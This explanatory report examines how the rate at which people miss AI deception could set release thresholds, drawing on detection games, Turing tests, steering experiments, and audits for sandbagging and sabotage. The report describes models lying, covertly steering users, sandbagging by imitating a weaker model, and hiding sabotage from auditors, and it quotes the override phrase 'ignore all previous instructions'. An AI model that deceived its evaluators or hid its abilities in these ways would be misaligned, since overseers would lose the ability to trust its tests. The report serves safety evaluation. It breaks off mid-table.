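# Setting AI deployment thresholds from how often people fail to detect AI deception

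## What a detection rate measures and what a deployment threshold does

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, mostly for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. A company that finds such an ability should, under its own published rules, add safeguards or withhold the model. Some tests now include human participants, who talk with the model or read what it writes, because testing the model alone cannot show whether people are deceived. Researchers can then calculate the miss rate, which is the share of the model's deceptions that participants failed to detect.

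If a developer finds that people miss 40% of a model's deceptions, it cannot decide from that figure alone whether to release the model. It needs to know what exactly the participants failed to notice and how often they wrongly suspected honest answers. The figure also comes from a test, where deception is usually common, while the decision concerns everyday use, where deception may be rare.

### Deception, manipulation and persuasion

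Deception means causing a person to believe something false in order to achieve some aim. An AI system that invents a reference by mistake misleads its user but does not deceive them, because the false belief serves none of the system's aims. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar definition from an earlier survey: "the systematic induction of false beliefs for non-truthful purposes".

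Persuasion covers any attempt to change what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes types of persuasion by how they work. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The paper defines deception as manipulation that works by deliberately planting a false belief.

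Other researchers define persuasion, deception and manipulation differently. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which concerns AI systems influencing one another, distinguishes a persuader, who supplies material that the target works into its own reasoning, from a deceiver, who tampers with the facts from which the target reasons. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, define manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Taken strictly, a definition that requires secrecy excludes every detected case, which makes the miss rate 100%. A usable miss rate therefore has to count all attempts, including the clumsy ones.

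What people fail to notice also varies, and the plainest case is a false statement. In RogueAI, an online detective game, a player questions two chatbots about a fictional crime and then shuts one off. The player knows that one of the chatbots has permission to lie about the facts. Players in a three-day Italian trial picked the deceptive chatbot in 56.6% of games, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

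An AI's hidden aim can be harder to detect because everything the AI says may be true. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. In one version of the shop, the researchers told a chatbot to steer customers towards those titles, and only 22.3% of the customers reported noticing any steering. When those customers named the titles they thought it was promoting, about 80% were sponsored. The rest wrongly believed the advice was impartial, which makes this a case of deception as well as manipulation.

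A detection rate depends partly on how researchers ask about deception. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), agents with hidden aims advised people on money and emotional problems. Nobody asked the participants about ulterior motives, but in the financial conversations 13.2% of those who talked with the basic manipulative agent raised the subject. More might well have done so if asked directly.

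People can also miss a false identity. In the Turing test, an interrogator chats with a person and a machine and must say which is which. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes the test as a measure of a model's ability to make people believe it is a real person. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish version in which 17 of 36 final judgments were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the underlying rate of correct answers could be anywhere from about 32% to 63%, which is far too wide a range to base a release rule on.

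These failures don't always occur together. A user who knows she is talking to a machine may still believe its false claims. Another may check every claim but never ask whose interests the advice serves. A 40% miss rate for false statements measures a different danger from a 40% miss rate for hidden aims, and a developer has no good reason to expect one rate to predict the other.

### Two ways of being wrong

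A person judging whether answers are deceptive can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of deceptive answers that the judge fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest answers that the judge flags. The table shows four imaginary judges who each see 100 deceptive and 100 honest answers, so the counts are also percentages.

| Judge | Deceptive, flagged | Deceptive, missed | Honest, flagged | Honest, passed | Overall accuracy |
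|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 45 | 55 | 5 | 95 | 70% |
| Even-handed | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 70% |
| Suspicious | 95 | 5 | 55 | 45 | 70% |
| Flags everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% |

The trusting, even-handed and suspicious judges have miss rates of 55%, 30% and 5%, but all reach 70% accuracy, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. A rule based on the miss rate alone would rank the judge who flags everything first, because that judge has a miss rate of zero despite being useless. A company could also easily game such a rule by warning participants in its own study that the model lies constantly, which would lower the miss rate.

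*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) shows that judges with similar overall accuracy can catch very different shares of lies. AI models judged 416 true statements and 284 lies, using instructions drawn from seven theories of lying. Accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8% across the theories, but the share of lies caught ranged from 12.8%, under a theory that people are mostly honest, to 78.3%, under one that tells the judge to distrust accounts that nobody could check. A judge that called every statement true would have been 59.4% accurate, better than the models were under any of the seven theories.

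Human judges' miss rate can also differ from their overall error rate. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games against a bot. Their overall error rate was therefore 32%, while their miss rate, the share of games against a bot in which they took it for a person, was 40%.

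A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. In the emotional conversations of *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 8.1% of participants voiced suspicion of the basic manipulative agent, but 2.5% voiced suspicion of a neutral one, and the differences between the agents were small enough to be due to chance. Every customer in the bookshop experiment met some form of promotion, so there is no unsteered group to compare with the 22.3% who noticed steering.

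*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports both a miss rate and a false-alarm rate. The researchers built chatbot conversations with manipulative turns at fixed points, such as hollow flattery or a slanted comparison of two hotels. Two of them judged 150 turns using a codebook, without knowing the script. Each flagged 45 of the 51 manipulative turns and 2 of the 99 neutral ones, a miss rate of about 12% and a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Ordinary participants planned a trip or prepared a talk with the same chatbot and could flag any message. Of these participants, 80% flagged no manipulative turns.

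Flags show whether people noticed a steered suggestion, which is different from whether they resisted it. In that experiment, one kind of on-screen warning lowered the share of steered suggestions that people accepted from 71.7% to 53.7%, without a matching rise in flagging.

### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard way to separate how well a judge can tell deceptive cases from honest ones from how readily the judge flags a case. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection among its uses. The theory assumes that each case arouses some degree of suspicion in the judge. Deceptive cases arouse more on average, but suspicion varies within each group, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The judge picks a cut-off and flags every case above it. Raising the cut-off produces fewer false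 alarms but more misses, and reducing both requires the curves to be further apart.

That distance, in standard deviations, is the judge's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of deceptive cases that the judge flags, or one minus the miss rate. For a proportion p, z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is roughly 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is roughly −1.

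For the trusting judge in the table, z(0.45) is −0.13 and z(0.05) is −1.64, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. The suspicious judge also has a d′ of about 1.5, so the two are equally good at telling lies from honest answers and differ only in how readily they accuse. The even-handed judge, with the same 70% accuracy, has a d′ of only 1.05. A judge who cannot tell lies from honest answers has a d′ of 0, and by convention so does the judge who flags everything. The two coders in the *AI Watchdog* study have a d′ of about 3.2. The AI judges under the theory that people are mostly honest had the second-best accuracy of the seven groups but a d′ of only about 0.08.

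Some tests present two candidates and ask which is the deceiver, as RogueAI does. The judge then has no cut-off to set and simply picks the more suspicious of the two. The difference between two independent impressions varies more than a single impression does, by a factor of √2, and the formula becomes:

d′ = √2 · z(proportion correct)

For the RogueAI players, z(0.566) is 0.166, so d′ is about 0.24. An unbiased judge with that sensitivity, judging one chatbot at a time, would be right about 55% of the time. Candussio and colleagues found that a simple rule based on the chatbots' wording identified the deceptive one 75.6% of the time, because its replies were shorter and less helpful. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.98, so the players failed to use a good deal of the evidence in the conversations.

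The result can also be negative. According to *Who are you?*, interrogators in a Turing test judged GPT-4.5, prompted to play a persona, to be the human in 73% of games. They were right in the other 27%, which gives a d′ of about −0.87. They noticed real differences between the person and the machine but drew the wrong conclusion about which was which.

The yes-or-no formula assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. Researchers can check this if judges rate their confidence, but not if judges only answer yes or no. The formula also fails when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe the usual corrections, such as replacing a rate of 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of cases. When both rates are 0, most researchers set d′ to 0. That value is doubtful for someone who flagged nothing while planning a holiday, because the person may have been unable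 to see the manipulation or may not have been looking for it.

### Why a test result does not carry over

The base rate is the share of cases that are deceptive. Experimenters often set it near one half, because a test with very few deceptive cases would need far more participants. In ordinary use of a released model, it might be one in a thousand or lower.

The same miss rate and false-alarm rate can have very different consequences when deception is rarer. In the coders' sample, about a third of the turns were manipulative, and 45 of each coder's 47 flags (96%) were right. If the same coders read 100,000 answers of which 100 were deceptive, they would catch 88 and miss 12, but they would also flag about 2,000 honest answers, so only about 4% of their flags would be right. An organisation that had to investigate every flag would soon stop investigating. Accuracy is not a useful guide here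 either, because a judge who never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

Real data from Markowitz and Levine show the same effect. AI judges given the theory that people are mostly honest, but no extra reading material, scored 50.6% on opinions about friends, half of which were lies. They scored 73.7% on a set of interviews about cheating, in which only 16% of the statements were lies. They could barely tell lies from truths in either set.

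The error rates are also likely to vary with the setting, because people who expect little deception demand more evidence before they accuse. The even-handed judge misses 30% of lies and wrongly flags 30% of honest answers, but people in daily life don't treat three in ten honest answers as lies. If the judge becomes more cautious and wrongly flags only 2%, with the same d′ of 1.05, the miss rate rises to 84%. A study that puts participants on their guard therefore likely underestimates the public's miss rate.

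The number of undetected deceptions that reach the public is the number of answers times the base rate of deception times the miss rate. A model that deceives in one answer per thousand, with a 40% miss rate, leaves 40 undetected deceptions in every 100,000 answers. A model that deceives in one answer per hundred leaves 100, even if people miss only 10%. Developers have to measure how often a model deceives separately from how well it does so. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds.

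### From a test result to a release decision

The rules that would have to use a detection rate already exist in frontier safety frameworks, which developers publish to state which test results for their most capable models require safeguards or stop a release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counts twelve companies with such policies. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and nine state conditions for halting a deployment.

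A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the framework requires added safeguards. Companies often describe it in words, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and must then decide which test results show that a model has reached it. Because tests are imprecise and models improve between them, a company may also set an alert threshold, a lower score indicating that a model may soon be near the capability threshold. A deployment threshold is a measured value that directly determines whether, or under what conditions, the company releases a model. As a hypothetical example, a company might order a larger study once participants miss 30% of a model's lies (an alert threshold) and refuse general release above 50% (a deployment threshold).

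A miss rate doesn't fit this scheme well, because a capability threshold is supposed to describe the model, while a miss rate also depends on the people who face it. In the *AI Watchdog* study, for example, the coders and the holiday planners used the same chatbot. A model could cross the threshold only because the participants changed.

The reasoning that connects a test result to a decision belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given deployment keeps risk acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence: the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and the people in charge use it to decide. A safety case covers one system in one setting, whereas a framework covers all of a company's frontier models. The four parts of a safety case are its objective,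 evidence, argument and scope. For deception, the objective might be to limit the harm from undetected lies, and the evidence would include the human test. The argument would have to explain why that test result is reason to expect harm to stay under the limit, and the scope would state which users and uses the claim covers. Buhl and colleagues argue that the developer must justify the threshold as well as show that the model stayed below it.

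An inability argument for current models is that they could not do serious harm even if they tried. Applied to deception, the claim would be that people catch a model's lies too often for it to mislead them on a scale that matters. This claim is only as good as the testers' effort to make the model lie well. Such effort is called elicitation, which means prompting or training a model so that a test shows the most it can do. METR found it in seven of the twelve policies it examined. Without elicitation, a low miss rate may mean only that the model lied less well in the test than it can. The model might even be sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on the test than it could.

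Small changes to a chatbot's instructions can greatly change how often people detect its manipulation. Smith and colleagues rewrote their manipulative chatbot to be subtler after participants in early interviews often saw through it unaided. In the bookshop experiment, telling the chatbot to conceal its purpose cut the share of customers who noticed any steering from 22.3% to 14.6%. It also cut the share who chose a sponsored book to 40.7%, from 61.2% when the chatbot pushed openly. Because the instruction that produced the highest miss rate did not produce the most influence, a developer who wants to test a model at its most dangerous has to decide which of the two to maximise.

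## Detection tests with untrained people

Psychologists measured how well people detect one another's lies for decades before the same test could be run on chatbots. In most of their experiments, some participants tell lies and truths, usually on video, and strangers then judge which are which. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of such experiments. The 24,483 judges worked in real time, without lie-detecting equipment or special training. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 messages of about 52 seconds each, half of which were lies.

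The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, a miss rate of 53% and a false-alarm rate of 39%. Their average d′ was 0.24.

Accuracy varied little between studies, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points after Bond and DePaulo allowed for chance variation. Suspicion varied much more. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to doubt more truths, and the share of statements they believed was unrelated to their accuracy. The miss rate in any one of these studies therefore depends heavily on how suspicious its judges were.

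Chatbot users mostly read text, but the lack of a face or voice may not make them much worse at detecting lies. Judges who read transcripts did about as well as judges who could hear the speaker, and better than judges who watched silent video. Talking with the liar gave no clear advantage over watching someone else do it. Some earlier exposure to the same speaker raised accuracy from 52.3% to 55.9%, so people who use one model every day may be slightly better at detecting its deception than new users.

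### Why people assume honesty

Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that these experiments make people look more vigilant than they are, because asking them about honesty makes them think of lying. According to his truth-default theory, people believe what others tell them until something prompts doubt. His favourite example is from psychology experiments, where researchers often have an assistant pose as another participant. The real participants almost never suspect it, and he writes that their accuracy is "near zero, not 54%".

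Levine regards the default as useful because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time. In a 1990 experiment, he and a colleague warned participants about possible deception, and the participants still leaned towards belief, though less strongly. Later experiments found that suspicion makes people better at recognising lies but worse at recognising truths, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. In signal detection theory, this means a warning shifts the judge's cut-off but leaves d′ roughly unchanged.

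Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe a rival explanation, the adaptive-lie-detector theory, in which people look for reliable cues and, when they find none, guess that the speaker is honest because most speakers are. The two theories differ most over people who have no reason to think about lying. In Levine's account, it never occurs to these people that the speaker might be lying. If they are instead guessing from experience, news reports about lying chatbots could gradually lower the public's miss rate, even without a warning in the conversation.

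Levine's work also gives a reason to be cautious about results from a single model. Judges tend to agree about whether a given speaker seems honest. Some liars seem honest to almost everyone, and some awkward honest people seem to be lying. Results therefore vary widely between experiments that use only a few speakers. Testing one AI model with one set of instructions is like running an experiment with one speaker, so the miss rate may be a poor guide to how often people would miss deception by another model.

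### Picking the liar from two chatbots

RogueAI, the detective game described earlier, replaces the human liar with a machine. Visitors to an Italian science festival played it on a shared computer. Both suspects ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the player could ask each up to four questions. Both chatbots were told in their instructions that the one judged guilty would be shut off permanently. The deceptive one was allowed but not required to lie, and was warned that it could be caught.

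Players reached a verdict in 415 of the 467 games they began, and 235 of those verdicts (56.6%) were correct. The 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 61%, so the players were probably slightly better than chance.

The game had three stories, and Candussio and colleagues could identify which one was played in 322 games. Players were right in 59.9% of games about an offensive e-mail, 55.4% about stolen bank passwords and 46.7% about a villain disguised as a superhero. Differences this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time, and only 92 games used the superhero story. If that story was harder, the reason may be, as the researchers suggest, that the chatbot was hiding its identity as well as its actions.

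Accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of questions players asked. Those who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Nearly two-thirds of players asked both chatbots much the same questions, which made no clear difference to accuracy. Players who asked about specific facts of the case did slightly worse than those who didn't.

Players who accused a chatbot directly were right in 50.6% of games, compared with 60.2% for players who did not. Candussio and colleagues suggest that accusers had already made up their minds and gave the chatbot a chance to issue a convincing denial. They report no significance test, but their figures imply about 154 games with an accusation and 261 without, and a gap that wide would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Players also chose whether to accuse, so those who did may have been the ones who were struggling to decide.

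*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested whether people are poor at detecting human lies because they rely on the wrong cues or because there are few good cues to find. In RogueAI there were good cues. The deceptive chatbot asked the player a question three times as often as the honest one did, and 29.8% of its answers contained a hedge such as "perhaps" or "probably", compared with 16.6% of the honest chatbot's. The simple rule mentioned earlier, which was right 75.6% of the time, was a statistical classifier that combined these two cues with answer length and ellipses. Of the four cues, questions to the player were the most useful.

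The comparison is a little unfair to the players, because the classifier was trained on games with known answers, while most visitors had no practice. The cue may also come partly from the researchers' instructions. In all three stories, they told the deceptive chatbot to divert certain questions about the crime, and replying with a question is an easy way to do that. Instructions to lie directly and confidently might remove the classifier's best evidence.

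### From games won to deceptions missed

A game with two suspects does not produce a miss rate directly, because a player who picks the wrong chatbot misses the liar and accuses an honest suspect at the same time. Signal detection theory provides a way to estimate one. It starts from the players' d′ of about 0.24, which happens to equal the average for human lies in Bond and DePaulo's data. The next step is to choose a false-alarm rate. If people judged one chatbot at a time and wrongly distrusted 5% of the honest ones, then:

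z(hit rate) = d′ + z(false-alarm rate) = 0.24 − 1.64 = −1.40

A z of −1.40 corresponds to a hit rate of about 8%, so these judges would miss about 92% of the deceptive chatbots. Someone who flagged 5% of chatbots at random would miss 95%. The classifier's d′ of about 0.98 gives a z of −0.66 and a hit rate of about 25%, so it would still miss about 75%.

The modest number of games adds little uncertainty to this estimate, since the ends of the confidence interval give miss rates of about 94% and 89%. The choice of false-alarm rate matters far more. If the players accused honest chatbots as often as Bond and DePaulo's judges accused honest people, the same d′ would give a miss rate of about 52%. A company could therefore report either 52% or 92% from the same games, depending on the false-alarm rate it thinks users will tolerate.

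The calculation relies on the normal, equally wide curves described earlier. If deceptive chatbots vary more than honest ones in how suspicious they seem, a cautious judge would catch more than 8%. The calculation also assumes that players form a separate impression of each chatbot, pick the more suspicious one and have no preference for either side of the screen. Finally, it assumes that players would be equally perceptive when judging only one chatbot. Ordinary users have no honest counterpart for comparison, so if the comparison helped the players, the true miss rate would be higher than calculated.

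The 92% also refers to whole conversations with a chatbot that was allowed to lie. Candussio and colleagues did not report how many of its answers were false. In some games it may have said little that was untrue, leaving the player almost nothing to detect.

### False identity

The 73% figure for GPT-4.5 given earlier comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Jones called the test "a game about lying for the models" in a UC San Diego press release, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The study included 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Interrogators questioned a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes.

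Jones and Bergen gave some models only background information about the game and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it had the persona and in 36% when it didn't. For Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the figures were 56% and 38%.

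The experiment also included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple written rules. Interrogators took it for the human in 23% of games. GPT-4.5 without the persona did not do significantly better, so a developer who tested it with only the short instruction would have had little evidence that it could pass as human more often than ELIZA. When the same model was given the persona, interrogators judged it human more often than they did the real person in the same game.

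The prompt also mattered more than the choice of participants. Adding the persona raised GPT-4.5's success by 33 percentage points with the Prolific participants and by 42 with the students. The gap between the two groups was 14 points without the persona and 6 with it. Jones and Bergen had found the persona through a fairly small search, trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. Someone with more time and a stronger motive might well find one that succeeds more than 73% of the time.

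They then repeated the test with new Prolific participants and a fixed time of 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona, and interrogators took it for the human in 59.3% of 150 games. Because the model changed along with the time limit, the extra time may not explain the fall from 73%. LLaMa is a better comparison because it was in both versions. Its success with Prolific participants fell from 64.7% to 55.6%, which suggests that longer conversations may help people somewhat, although the drop could be chance.

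The table converts the two-way choices into miss rates as before. In the Turing-test rows, a miss means mistaking a machine for a person, and a false alarm means mistaking a person for a machine.

| Judge and target | Correct choices | d′ | Missed at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogators, ELIZA | 77% | 1.0 | 73% |
| Style classifier, RogueAI | 75.6% | 0.98 | 75% |
| Interrogators, GPT-4.5 without persona | 64% | 0.5 | 87% |
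| Players, RogueAI | 56.6% | 0.24 | 92% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 0 | 95% |
| Interrogators, GPT-5 with persona, 15 minutes | 41% | −0.3 | 98% |
| Interrogators, GPT-4.5 with persona | 27% | −0.87 | 99% |

Suppose a company refused general release to any model whose deceptions people miss more than half the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. Every target in the table would fail, including ELIZA. A model would pass only if judges reached a d′ of about 1.64, which means choosing correctly in about 88% of two-way tests. Raising the limit to 90% would let through GPT-4.5 without its persona but block it with the persona. The miss rates are close together near the top of the scale, and d′ separates the systems more clearly.

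Jones and Bergen found no trait that reliably predicted an interrogator's accuracy, including age, knowledge of language models and frequent chatbot use. Most people made small talk. The most accurate were the few who said something bizarre or tried a jailbreak, such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions. It isn't clear whether these tactics improve accuracy or whether skilled interrogators are just more likely to use them.

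Readers of a news article can't question its writer. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, who rated short news texts on two scales, one from machine-written to human-written and the other from fake to legitimate. The separate scales matter because a machine can write an accurate report. Six models, from small open models to GPT-4o, generated the machine-written texts, and the ratings didn't clearly distinguish any model's texts from human writing. Average ratings for human and machine texts were almost the same.

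Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably tell machine-written text from human writing, but their study is weak evidence for this. About 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the judgments followed the same split, only about 46 concerned human writing. With so few, the study could easily have missed an ability to tell them apart as large as the d′ of 0.24 for human lies. The paper also reports a median of 12 texts per person, which doesn't fit its totals of 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, or about 2.2 each. This inconsistency makes it hard to interpret the paper's finding that accuracy falls after about 30 texts.

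Participants who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. In the Turing tests, by contrast, knowledge of language models made no difference. Loth and colleagues also found two groups of participants, one that distrusted most texts and one that trusted most, regardless of who had written them. Bond and DePaulo's studies of human lies differed from one another in much the same way.

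### Beating a deceptive model without detecting its lies

One experiment seems to show the opposite. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports on members of the public who played So Long Sucker online against three AI opponents in early 2026. In this bargaining game, players form alliances and must eventually betray them to win. People won 535 of 605 completed games (88.4%), whereas four equally skilled players would each win about a quarter. Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7% of games against people, although it had won 70% of the most complex games against other models, partly by persuading them to deposit their chips in an "alliance bank" that it later closed.

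The report attributes the human players' success to infighting among the AI players, "not superior deception detection". When an AI player captured chips, it took them from another AI 86% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if it had picked among its three opponents at random. People could wait while the models took each other's chips. About one in ten of the games people opened reached the end, but few people seem to have quit because they were losing. The human had already been eliminated in only 0.7% of the games abandoned after play had begun.

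Nobody asked the players which promises they believed, so the game yields no miss rate. It does show that people can do well against deceptive models without judging each statement correctly, provided they expect betrayal and don't depend on any one promise. A customer who follows a chatbot's advice about a loan has less protection, because she may lose money by believing one false statement, even if she detects many others.

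### From the test to ordinary use

All the detection tests with AI put participants on their guard, which probably lowers the miss rate. If Levine is right that unprompted people hardly ever detect lies, the public's miss rate could be close to 100%, no matter how well the same people detect lies in a game.

Other features of the tests may make people look worse at detecting deception than they are. According to Levine, people outside the laboratory catch lies mainly by checking facts, considering motives and using what they already know. RogueAI's crimes were fictional, so players had little evidence beyond what the chatbots told them. The stakes were also low. RogueAI players lost nothing by choosing wrongly, Jones and Bergen offered no reward for accuracy, and only about 12% of the groups in Bond and DePaulo's data had any special incentive to do well. A person deciding whether to transfer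 her savings might be more careful, although none of these experiments tested whether that would help.

The AI systems also lied because researchers had asked or permitted them to. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used unusually explicit instructions, which stated that the user had signed a waiver accepting possible deception and that the model was "authorised to lie directly" to win the user over to a particular answer. Such permission lets researchers study how people respond to a model's lies, but not how often the model would lie without it. A model deceiving for some aim of its own might also do it differently, perhaps more carefully than RogueAI's chatbot, whose evasions partly followed a script.

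Most of these results come from models that newer ones have since replaced. The news study included GPT-3.5, and RogueAI used GPT-4.1. The Turing tests show no simple trend towards people missing more of what newer models do. GPT-5 did worse in the longer test than GPT-4.5 did in the shorter one, but it used a persona that Jones and Bergen had chosen before GPT-5 was part of the experiment. A prompt that suits one model may not bring out the most convincing behaviour in the next, so a developer would have to search for effective prompts again before measuring each new model's miss rate.

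## Tests with experts and aided judges, and whose detection rate should count

Instead of relying on the public to notice deception, developers can hire specialists and give them access to the inside of the model and software designed to detect lies. Experience alone may not help much, since police officers and other professionals did little better than anyone else at judging human lies in Bond and DePaulo's data. But auditors can test an AI model in ways that police officers can't test a person, such as by questioning it thousands of times or retraining it to see what changes.

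### Auditors looking for a planted fault

Researchers test auditors by training a model to have a hidden fault and asking people who don't know what the fault is to find it. Marks and colleagues did this with four teams in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Three of the four found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With so few teams, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

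Sheshadri and colleagues measured how much various tools help an AI investigator, used in place of human teams, find hidden behaviours. They trained 56 models to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and let the investigator make ten guesses about each model. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, which used another AI to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. No tool that worked on the model's internal activity did as well, and one of them lowered success to 22.3%. Some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but didn't help the investigator, which used them too little or couldn't pick out the useful output. Human auditors may use such tools better, but a developer can't assume that giving auditors more access will reduce the number of behaviours they miss.

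The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a game that also measured false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models for another team to audit. Two sandbagged unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were innocent, but two of those had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to attract suspicion. Marks and colleagues had not included innocent models built to mislead the auditors.

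In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and measure the models' internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly, a sandbagger called Oak. They accused all three innocent models and missed the other sandbagger, Cedar, writing that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar had learned to copy the answers of a weaker model, so its deliberate mistakes looked unintentional. The measurements of internal activity suggested that Cedar was sandbagging, but the auditors didn't trust them enough to act on them.

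The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on one correct example raised its scores sharply, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The auditors also cleared one innocent model. But they did not have time to run this test on the task where Oak was sandbagging, and they stopped suspecting Oak. They finished with two of the five models classified correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers in each phase, so permission to train the models left the miss rate at 50% and only reduced the false alarms from three to two.

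Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and a handful of models cannot give a reliable detection rate. The game does show how expectations produce false alarms. The auditors were 95% confident that one innocent model was sandbagging, partly because they had expected it to be more capable. It was a copy of a small model that they already had and trusted, padded to look larger. Developers could also remove this kind of sandbagging without knowing which models were doing it, because training on a single correct example brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers.

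Auditors do much better when a model doesn't try to hide its behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. One person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two innocent ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. The difference between five right out of five and one out of five is probably due more to how well the models hid than to the auditors' skill.

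### Sabotaged research and the AUC

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested individual auditors in a larger experiment. A human researcher, standing in for a future deceptive AI, carried out 10 AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated them while secretly trying to change the main conclusion. This produced 10 honest and 12 sabotaged records. Twenty-five auditors with varying experience of the field carried out 104 audits. For each audit, they had 90 minutes of working time, the full record, two audits written by an AI model, and unlimited computing power to rerun the experiments. They knew that half the records were likely to be sabotaged, and they estimated the probability that each one was.

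The auditors' miss rate depends on the lowest probability that counts as a flag. At a cutoff of 54%, they missed 49% of the sabotaged records and flagged 31% of the honest ones. At a cutoff of 30%, they missed 18% but flagged 73% of the honest ones.

The area under the curve, or AUC, measures a judge's performance across all possible cut-offs. Researchers plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each cut-off, join the points and measure the area under the line. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. A judge who guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1.

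The auditors' AUC was 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have been guessing. An AUC can be compared with the share of correct choices in a test with two suspects, because both measure how often the guilty one looks more suspicious. Candussio and colleagues found that festival visitors who played RogueAI chose correctly 56.6% of the time. The auditors may still be better at detecting deception than the visitors, because their task was far harder. But a developer who hires experts for hard cases may end up with a detection rate much like the public's on easy ones. Assuming the same bell curves as before, auditors with an AUC of 0.59 and a 5% false-alarm rate would miss about 91% of sabotaged records.

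Auditors also need to know what is wrong before they can fix it. The human auditors had 155 opportunities to identify a particular act of sabotage. They identified it fully in 17% of these and missed it completely in 74%. The strongest AI models did better on average, even though they could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 had an AUC of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the acts of sabotage, although its lead over the human auditors could be due to chance. One AI-written audit given to the human auditors contained a full explanation of an act of sabotage, but none of them then identified it, even partly.

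### Judges with an AI lie detector

Something similar happened when ordinary people received advice from a lie detector. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge ten short written accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation. Half were lies. Each account came with a verdict that the researchers had invented but participants believed came from an AI system. The verdict appeared as a point on a scale from "lie" to "truth", with points nearer the ends meaning greater confidence. The verdicts were right 89% of the time for one group and 54% of the time for the other, and both groups were told how accurate their system was.

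| | AUC of the verdicts alone | AUC of the people who saw them |
|---|---|---|
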